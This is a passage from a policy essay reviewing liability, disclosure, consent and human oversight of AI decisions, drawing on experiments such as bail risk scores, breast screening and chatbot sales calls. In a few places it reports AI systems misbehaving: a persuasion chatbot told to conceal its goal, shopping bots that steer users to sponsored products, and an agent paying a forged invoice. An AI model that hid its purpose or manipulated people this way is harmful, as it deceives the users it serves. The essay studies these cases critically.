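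A legislature could also raise the award to make up for the victims who never claim. If a victim has a 5% chance of claiming and winning, the award for a €2,000 loss would have to be €40,000. American courts sometimes award punitive damages on this reasoning, but Article 82 of the GDPR doesn't allow them. Awards this far above the loss also give people a strong reason to invent claims.

A duty to buy insurance guarantees that money is available, but insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, which exclude harm to victims who never claim. On these numbers, the insurer would save €0.08 per payment if the company installed the check, so it has no more reason to insist on the check than the company has to buy it. If every company pays the same premium whatever its record, insurance gives a company no incentive to install the check.

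Victims are most certain to be compensated when they don't have to sue. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people and very small businesses tricked by a fraudster into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 and usually within five business days. The victim doesn't need to prove that a bank was at fault, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. But the rule assumes that the fraudster deceived a person, so it isn't clear that it covers a payment an AI agent decided to make.

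### Three objections to paying for harm

**Money can't repair some harms.** Several families have sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot companions, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. No award could make up for such harm, but courts award money for deaths because it supports the survivors and gives companies a financial reason to prevent more deaths. These are good reasons to have liability, but not to rely on it alone. When the harm is irreversible, a condition that applies before the action, such as giving a human final authority over it, protects people better.

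Compensation after the fact cannot work for a catastrophe so large that no court could make anyone pay for it. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages in smaller cases where a developer's system came close to causing such a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it created while it still existed and had money.

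**The firm may be unable to pay.** Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Under American law, bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, and people with unsettled claims then compete with its other creditors. A firm that could go bankrupt also has less reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it owns.

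Compulsory insurance, as for car drivers, is the standard way to protect victims when the liable company can't pay. The law can also make several companies liable for the same harm, so that the victim can collect from whichever is solvent. The EU's product liability directive does this, and it allows member states to set up funds for victims of insolvent firms, preferably without taxpayers' money. A fund paid for by the whole industry would compensate victims, but careful developers would be paying for harm caused by reckless ones.

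**People can come to treat a payment for harm as the price of being allowed to cause it.** *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents for collecting their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a fee that entitled them to be late. An employer might similarly budget for compensating wrongful dismissals and stop worrying about them.

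An economist might answer that a firm should go ahead if it would still profit after paying for all the harm it causes. The company in the example above doesn't meet that condition, because it pays only €0.10 for every €2 of harm. Even full compensation would not take the victim's wishes into account. The actors' contracts are less open to this objection because they set a price for replicas but let an actor who dislikes the price refuse. When a firm knowingly causes harm, courts can also order it to stop, and if it ignores the order, it faces penalties that it can't treat as an ordinary cost.

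### The human reviewer as a liability shield

A human reviewer can reduce what a firm pays without reducing the harm. After the warehouse manager signs the dismissal, the employer can say that the manager would have dismissed the worker anyway, which makes it harder for her to prove that the software caused her loss. Where liability depends on carelessness, the employer can present the review as evidence of reasonable care. If a court finds the manager's involvement meaningful, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies, so the worker has one breach instead of two on which to base a claim for damages.

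The reviewer may also absorb the blame, as what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge". In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber still settled with Herzberg's family, so the driver shielded the company more from prosecution than from paying compensation.

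Employers generally have to pay for their employees' mistakes at work. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar principle to the GDPR in 2024, when it held that a company can't avoid liability under Article 82 just by blaming an employee who ignored instructions. A human reviewer may therefore protect an AI system's developer more than the reviewer's own employer, since the developer can argue that the reviewer should have caught the error. The Product Liability Directive blocks this argument for the harms it covers. If a hospital's software recommends a fatal dose because of a defect and a doctor approves it, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient's family.

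The directive allows reduced compensation if the injured person was at fault, which matters for AI agents because the person who reviews an action is often the one it harms. The directive doesn't cover the baker's €4,800, but many national laws on contracts and negligence also reduce damages for the victim's own carelessness. If he taps "approve" on the forged invoice, the agent's developer can say that he authorised the payment and should have noticed the new account number. This gives the developer a financial reason to ask for his approval as often as possible, even for payments he can't check.

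## Experiments and surveys with people affected by AI decisions

Requiring disclosure helps people only if they can act on the information, and requiring consent protects them only if their answer reflects what they want. Researchers have tested whether these conditions hold, but more often for sales calls and cookie banners than for dismissals or loan decisions.

### What people do when a machine identifies itself

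In a field experiment published in 2019 as *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

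Sales fell less when the disclosure came later or the customer had experience with AI. Sellers therefore have a commercial reason to delay the notice until the customer has nearly decided, when it is least useful to the customer. The researchers attribute the lost sales to prejudice against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. But it was competent at selling, and some customers who declined may have been better off without the product.

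Disclosure seems to put people off less when they want what the machine is offering. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (2026), Xu, Dai and Yan had a voice bot call 11,000 truck drivers on behalf of a truck-sharing platform. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the bot disclosed that it was a machine.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI identified itself at the start, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. The study had no comparison group with an undisclosed AI, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of disclosure. Applicants in the AI group rated the interview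 about as highly as those in the human group and were about as likely to accept a job offer. However, applicants knew that human recruiters would make every hiring decision, and they might have reacted differently to an AI that could reject them.

### The cost of honesty

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people trusted someone less when that person admitted to using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Adding that a human had reviewed the AI's output didn't prevent the drop.

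Schilke and Reimann later tested a case close to the warehouse dismissal in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants were also told that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Average trust in the director was 2.38 among those told and 2.81 among the rest, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be between 0.04 and 0.82 points, although a replication found the same pattern. The AI only wrote the letter, and people might react more strongly to software that chose whom to dismiss, especially if it chose them.

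The penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found no sign of it among professional programmers reviewing each other's code, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. But the disclosure in that study named a human as the author and AI as an assistant, and programmers can judge code directly, while a rejected job applicant usually can't examine the work behind the rejection.

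Where there is a penalty for disclosing AI use, people who stay silent avoid it unless someone finds out. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, 39% said they disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and another 7% avoided disclosing it at all. But according to *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the researchers' own summary from the University of Arizona, trust falls most when other people uncover the AI use, so disclosing it may still be the better policy.

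An operator that cares only about money will disclose if:

**cost of disclosing < chance of discovery × cost of being discovered**

In the earlier lending example, notices for 10,000 applicants cost €5,000. Suppose that 2% of applicants go elsewhere after reading the notice, and that each would have brought the lender €150 in profit. Disclosure then costs €35,000 in total. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine and lost business after discovery must exceed €350,000 for disclosure to be cheaper than concealment. These invented figures show why Colorado's 60-day period for correcting violations matters. A lender that can usually escape a penalty by sending the notices after the attorney general complains risks little beyond bad publicity.

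Schilke and Reimann conclude that a legislature that mandates disclosure should also enforce it robustly, because otherwise those who comply bear an undue burden. Enforcement by private platforms may not be enough, because a platform can have a reason to be lenient that a public regulator doesn't. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a platform that requires creators to label AI content sometimes does best with only a moderate penalty for concealment, because it wants to keep valuable AI content.

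### A label or an explanation

In most of these experiments, people learned only that someone had used AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared that kind of notice with a more informative one. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. The first group saw no notice. The second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including which position to argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

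The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label. Participants noticed the label, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it correctly. But at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost no information. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. Participants who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, which gives a campaign good reason to prefer the label.

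Even a warning about purpose can be too vague. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested shopping chatbots that steered customers towards sponsored products, in two studies with 2,012 participants. In one condition, participants read that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The paper reports that this wasn't enough to make the persuasion apparent to them. The two experiments measured different things, but a general warning gives people less information than the instructions themselves.

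In an experiment with 40 news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) found that only detailed disclosures lowered trust, while both detailed and one-line disclosures led readers to check sources more. The sample is small, but the result illustrates why lost trust is a poor measure of a notice's value, since a reader who checks a source because of a notice has used it as intended.

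The poster beside the warehouse's time clock is like the AI label, and a letter attributing the dismissal to three weeks of low scan counts is more like the chatbot's instructions. The comparison is limited, because a person who recognises persuasion can resist it alone, while the worker needs her employer to reopen the decision.

### Consent and the design of the question

Researchers have studied cookie banners more than any other kind of consent request. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) tested eight designs on 40 participants. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the request blocked the page or appeared as a banner made no difference.

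Other experiments suggest that habit matters as much as layout. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, first published in 2021, 228 people visited news sites whose requests varied in whether agreement was the default, whether the design emphasised it and whether refusing took extra steps. Most participants agreed whatever the design. A second experiment, with 255 people, reversed the nudges to favour refusal, and more people refused when refusal was the default or agreeing was made harder. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a warning that many banner experiments are small and that people click "accept" because they are used to having no real choice.

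Companies use these effects. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86% of those with a "reject" option used visual cues to encourage acceptance. The hypothetical lender would have a similar motive, because it must pay €30 for a manual assessment whenever an applicant refuses its software.

People probably read a request about their job or loan more carefully than a cookie banner, but manipulative design can still influence them when the stakes are higher. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested such designs with a service that cost money. *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022) reports that participants accepted the service almost four times as often with these designs as with a neutral one. A high rate of agreement to automated lending would therefore be weak evidence that applicants wanted it, unless the lender made refusing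 as easy as agreeing.

A neutral layout also doesn't help applicants who, unlike website visitors, have a lot to lose by refusing. Even a choice without an obvious penalty can hurt them. In the Philippine trial, 78% of those who could choose picked the AI interviewer, and they had lower test scores on average, so an employer could use the choice to judge applicants. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from this trial. In the model, applicants gain from having a choice if employers ignore it, but if employers use it in hiring, weaker applicants end up worse off than under random assignment. A consent duty for hiring would therefore work better if it also barred employers from judging applicants by their answer. The same could apply to lending, where a borrower's request for a manual assessment could make the lender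 suspect a problem.

### Whether a human decision seems fairer

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The researchers varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system.

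| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |
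| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |

The table includes versions of human final authority, consent and disclosure, but not compensation, which the experiment didn't test. On average, participants valued having a human decider about as much as preventing two-thirds of wrongful rejections. A minority with strong views can influence this average, so it doesn't show that most people would accept three times as many errors to have a human decide.

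People's preference for a human decision did not grow as the system made more mistakes. The human's advantage was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The value of an appeal, of the option to start with a human and of an audit also stayed nearly constant. If people wanted a human only to catch mistakes, these values should have risen with the error rate. The result fits the argument from dignity, since people may value a human decision as a sign of respect. It also fits a more practical explanation that Wang and colleagues mention, that people may doubt an appeal will work in a system that makes many mistakes. Since the lowest error rate was 10%, the experiment can't show what people would prefer if the machine were almost always right.

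Not everyone prefers a human decision-maker. In a 2024 study with 9,000 respondents, Bansak and Paulson asked whether a human or an algorithm should decide on bank loans and on releasing defendants before trial. When the two were described as performing equally well, people tended to favour the human. But this result came from a subset of respondents who expected humans to perform better in reality, and another group preferred algorithms. Some of the apparent preference for human judgment may therefore be a belief about accuracy, which could change with experience.

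Job seekers valued a process in which AI screens applicants first, and no human sees the people it rejects, only three points less than one in which a human decides about everyone (first two rows of the table). The words "human decides" seem to reassure people even when the human can't help them. This should worry anyone who designs a human-review rule, because an employer could gain much of that approval by having a human sign off on the AI's decisions without reviewing them.

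People also judge a decision process by whether the outcome favours them. In an experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), workers on an online platform rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. The outcome affected their ratings more than learning that the algorithm was biased against some groups. In ten studies by Yalcin and colleagues (2022), people who received good news, such as an accepted application, reacted less positively when the decision came from an algorithm rather than a human. After a rejection, it made less difference who had decided.

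People who receive adverse decisions may care less than successful applicants about who made the first decision, which is awkward for a rule meant to protect them. They do seem to value a later human review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a human manager reviewed their case after an AI rejection. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. For those borrowers, the 45 days that Colorado's rules allow for a human review could be a bigger problem than the use of software in the first decision.

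### What people tell pollsters

Opinion surveys reach a broader public, but their results depend heavily on the question. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults whether they favoured or opposed employers' use of AI in hiring. While 71% opposed and 7% favoured using AI to make final hiring decisions, only 41% opposed using it to review applications, even though an automated review can also end an application.

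In the same survey, 66% of people said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. The health care question describes a provider who uses AI, so it doesn't measure opposition to AI making the final decision. Pew conducted the survey two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, when few respondents had used anything like today's systems.

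Pew's 2025 surveys are more recent but less specific. In one, 52% of American workers were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace and 36% were hopeful, but Pew did not ask them who should make hiring or firing decisions. In another, Pew asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. A majority accepted at least a small role in identifying crime suspects, which is very different from letting AI decide a criminal sentence.

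People also don't always act on what they tell pollsters. Among the American job seekers in 2026, belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring averaged 2.85 on a five-point scale, but intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. Someone who needs a job may apply through a system she considers illegitimate, so a large number of applications doesn't show that applicants approve of the system.

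The 78% who chose an AI interviewer in the Philippines were applying for real jobs, so their choice is better evidence of behaviour than a survey answer. It is consistent with 71% of Americans opposing AI making final hiring decisions, because a human kept that decision in the trial. The trial and the survey also differed in country, kind of job and year. The trial's results may have surprised applicants who expected a machine to treat them worse. In the AI group, 9.73% received job offers, against 8.70% in the human group, and applicants were about half as likely to report gender discrimination. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm, which had no role in the analysis.

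Stated preferences have further limitations. In the job seekers' experiment, respondents gave up nothing to get the features, while a real appeal takes time and may fail. They also had to choose one of two systems and couldn't reject both. Most importantly, their answers can't show whether a human reviewer would make better decisions.

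## Experiments with people who review AI outputs

A reviewer can correct an AI system's mistakes, but can also change outputs that were right. Suppose the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs. After the review, the share of wrong decisions is:

**final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs cuts an error rate of 10% to 6.9%. But the same reviewer raises an error rate of 2% to 2.18%, because there are few errors left to find and many correct outputs to spoil. Review reduces errors only if:

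**e × d > (1 − e) × f**

This reviewer improves decisions only if the system is wrong in more than about 2.4% of cases. A reviewer who helps today may therefore make decisions worse once the developer has made the system more accurate.

The earlier lending example assumed that a loan officer would correct 100 of 400 wrongful refusals and make no new mistakes. If the officer also wrongly changed 1% of the other 9,600 decisions, that would add 96 errors, and the lender would be spending €150,000 a year to reduce the total by four.

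The formula gives every error the same weight, which is often wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 of the baker's payments would go to a fraudster, losing him €2,000, while wrongly blocking a genuine payment costs him €5 in phone calls. If he corrects 40% of errors and wrongly blocks 1% of genuine payments, his error rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.06%, but his expected loss falls from €2.00 to €1.25 per payment, before counting his time. When one kind of error costs much more than the other, each side of the condition needs to be multiplied by the cost of the kind of error it counts.

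### Whether the reviewer is the better judge

In an early experiment with laypeople, reported in *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers in the United States to estimate the risk that defendants would be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant assessed 25 real defendants. Courts had released all of them, so the researchers knew the outcomes. Participants who saw a statistical risk score raised fewer false alarms than those who didn't, but they would have done better by copying the score. They couldn't tell how accurate the score was in the cases they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

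*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, as human final authority requires.

When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

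The hotel and bird tasks in the table come from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, and the pretrial figures are Green and Chen's. The diagnosis figures come from a trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and physicians.

| Task and measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 55% | 73% | 69% |
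| Identifying birds, accuracy | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Predicting pretrial risk, false alarms (lower is better) | 17.7% | 10.1% | 14.8% |
| Diagnosing written cases, median score | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The AI was equally accurate with hotel reviews and birds, so its error rate can't explain the different results. The interface and pool of participants were also the same. Participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors with the birds, but with the hotel reviews they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

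Some laws, such as Article 26 of the EU AI Act, require a competent reviewer. If the goal is accuracy, the reviewer's competence has to be measured against the system's, because a physician who is highly competent by professional standards may still lower the accuracy of a system that diagnoses better than physicians do.

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract their results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and many of the experiments involved writing or other joint work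 rather than review. Still, the two analyses reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

### Automation bias

Seeing the machine's output can reduce the reviewer's skill, which the formula treats as fixed. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

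These numbers can serve as rough values in the formula. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and departed from 17.7% of the right ones, so their review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about 28% of cases. For the inexperienced group, the AI would have to be wrong in more than half. Review probably works better in real screening, because the experiment's suggestions were fake and were wrong far more often than those of products in use, and no patient depended on the answer. Still, the experiment shows that even specialists can follow bad advice on a task they know well.

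An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead reviewers. In a small eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined the same cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI.

Under Colorado's act, a reviewer must not "default to the system output". These experiments suggest that reviewers can do this without being lazy or indifferent. People also defer to human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A legal ban on deferring can make an employer responsible when reviewers defer, but it doesn't help reviewers notice that they are doing it.

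### Selective adherence

Reviewers can also show *selective adherence*, accepting a machine's output when it fits what they already believe and overriding it when it doesn't. This is a particular problem for laws that rely on people to prevent discrimination, because a reviewer may add bias instead of removing it.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned more if the people they chose did well at adding numbers (in the hiring version) or paid back more money (in the lending version). Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from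 a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

People who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. They were just as likely to follow this AI as the fair one, even though they knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

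But participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always accepting its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias. Their results also show that reviewers can ignore much of an AI's useful advice and still be influenced by its discriminatory bias.

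The evidence for selective adherence is more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, but those preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. Green and Chen found a clearer imbalance. When the risk score was higher than people's unaided estimate, it moved their predictions 25.9% more for black defendants than for white ones.

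A risk score can also change people's priorities. In a later experiment by the same two researchers, with 2,140 laypeople, seeing a risk score made participants more cautious about giving government loans and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. Their predictions became more accurate, but they also began to treat risk as more important. A law requiring reviewers to consider all the evidence wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since a reviewer could consider everything and still give risk more weight.

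In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Protection from retaliation, as in the EU's Platform Work Directive, helps reviewers who want to object, but it does little to influence a manager who thinks supporting the company's system is part of the job.

Results from one simulated task may not carry over to a real personnel department. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring.

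### A judge and radiologists at work

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail. The assessment used age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) analyses data from the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data covering 1,891 cases.

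The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The researchers found the same problem when they asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to decide.

Errors in bail decisions are hard to measure because nobody knows whether a person whom the judge didn't release on a signature would have stayed out of trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the range of results consistent with the data. They also varied how bad an unnecessary cash bail was considered to be relative to a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable to the assessment if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent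 crime, a ratio of 0.35 was enough. Someone who thinks mistaken releases are much worse could reach a less certain answer.

This is good evidence for leaving the decision with the judge, but it gives little support for buying the assessment. It also fits the wider literature on courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

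The judge may have done better than the score because a hearing reveals facts beyond age and criminal history, although the trial didn't test this. Colorado's requirement to consider "relevant primary evidence" is based on the same idea. In the warehouse, a manager has an advantage over the software if they open the scanner's repair record, but not if they check only the scan counts, as California's SB 947 allows.

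The largest trial with a clear benefit randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software rated each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination rated 1 to 9, and two read each one rated 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also see the software's advice as they read.

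Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026. According to Sánchez, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were equally rare. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though this could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure deaths or the detection of harmless cancers. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the extra detections suggest a real benefit, because most of those cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

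The Swedish trial tested a better use of radiologists' attention. In Norwegian data, the software version used in the trial gave its highest rating to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. Sending examinations with that rating to two radiologists put most of the second readings where they were likely to matter. The trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the software.

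Most laws on human review require a reviewer for a type of decision or when the affected person asks, rather than allocating reviewers' attention this way. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, which is closer to the old Swedish system of two readers for every case. A lender could instead give every application a brief review and add a second reviewer when the software is unsure, but this works only if the software makes more mistakes when it is unsure.

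### People checking language models

A mark on a mammogram directs the radiologist to a place that is easy to check. A language model usually gives a finished answer in fluent prose, and checking it can take as much thought as producing it. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI helped radiologists in Sweden, while physicians with GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those without it, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, but most of its advantage disappeared when physicians used it. The trial, which had 50 physicians, didn't establish why. Those using GPT-4 may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

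Models newer than GPT-4 may give better advice, but if physicians can't tell when to accept it, the performance gap between the model alone and physicians using it may grow.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and accept bad answers. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, despite their training. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

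*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which a model was unsure, where human help should be most useful. When people saw the model's two leading answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time if it was right and 61% if it was wrong. Only 28.9% of those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show the same over-reliance.

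People's behaviour can show when they aren't checking an AI's output carefully. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises that experiment's results for 77 participants, who took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who relied on the model too much often skipped reading the task and copied whole paragraphs. More careful users read the task first and looked closely at particular passages. An employer could look for similar signs in its review logs, such as a manager approving a dismissal without opening the file. But staff who know that the log records this may open files without reading them.

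Review can also help by stopping bad work rather than fixing it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested human checkpoints in social science research done by language models. The checkpoints helped most with an obscure historical dataset, where the models were least reliable, as the formula predicts. Even with the checkpoints, many studies failed to make a credible case about cause and effect.

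### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Deciding before seeing the output.** Green and Chen ran a follow-up with 1,888 online workers, who predicted either pretrial risk or loan defaults. Some saw the risk score immediately, while others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. On a scale where 0 is the performance of people without a score and 1 is the performance of the score alone, deciding first raised the result from 0.46 to 0.60 for pretrial risk and from 0.68 to 0.82 for loans, still below the score alone. Part of the gain came from people learning to predict better by comparing their predictions with the score.

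Breast cancer screening offers a more realistic example. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their first judgment. If the AI found an examination suspicious, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading.

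Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's output is the remedy that most closely fits the ban on defaulting to the output. One of the standards Colorado considered would have let employers rely on a judgment recorded before the manager saw the score. The drawback is that someone must assess every case in full.

**Explanations.** Colorado requires reviewers to understand the main factors behind an output, and the EU AI Act requires that they be able to interpret it. The evidence that explanations improve decisions is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024. In their 2026 analysis, people improved more when the AI's output came with an explanation, but the studies with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. In the follow-up on risk scores, people who saw the main reasons for a score did about as well as those who saw only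 the number. They relied on the score more when it was more accurate in the loan version, but less when it was more accurate in the pretrial version.

Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping a physician spot mistakes. Explanations generated after the fact may not describe how the system reached its result. They can still help the person affected. The warehouse worker knows her scanner is faulty, so she can learn much more from "low scan counts over three weeks" than a manager who has never used the scanner.

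**Time.** One question under Colorado's rules is whether the decision-maker had the time reasonably necessary to analyse other information. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people wait for the AI's answer, ask for it or decide before seeing it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with simply showing the answer and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A forced pause also doesn't make a workload manageable, and a manager who must wait 30 seconds before clicking "approve" may spend them on another task.

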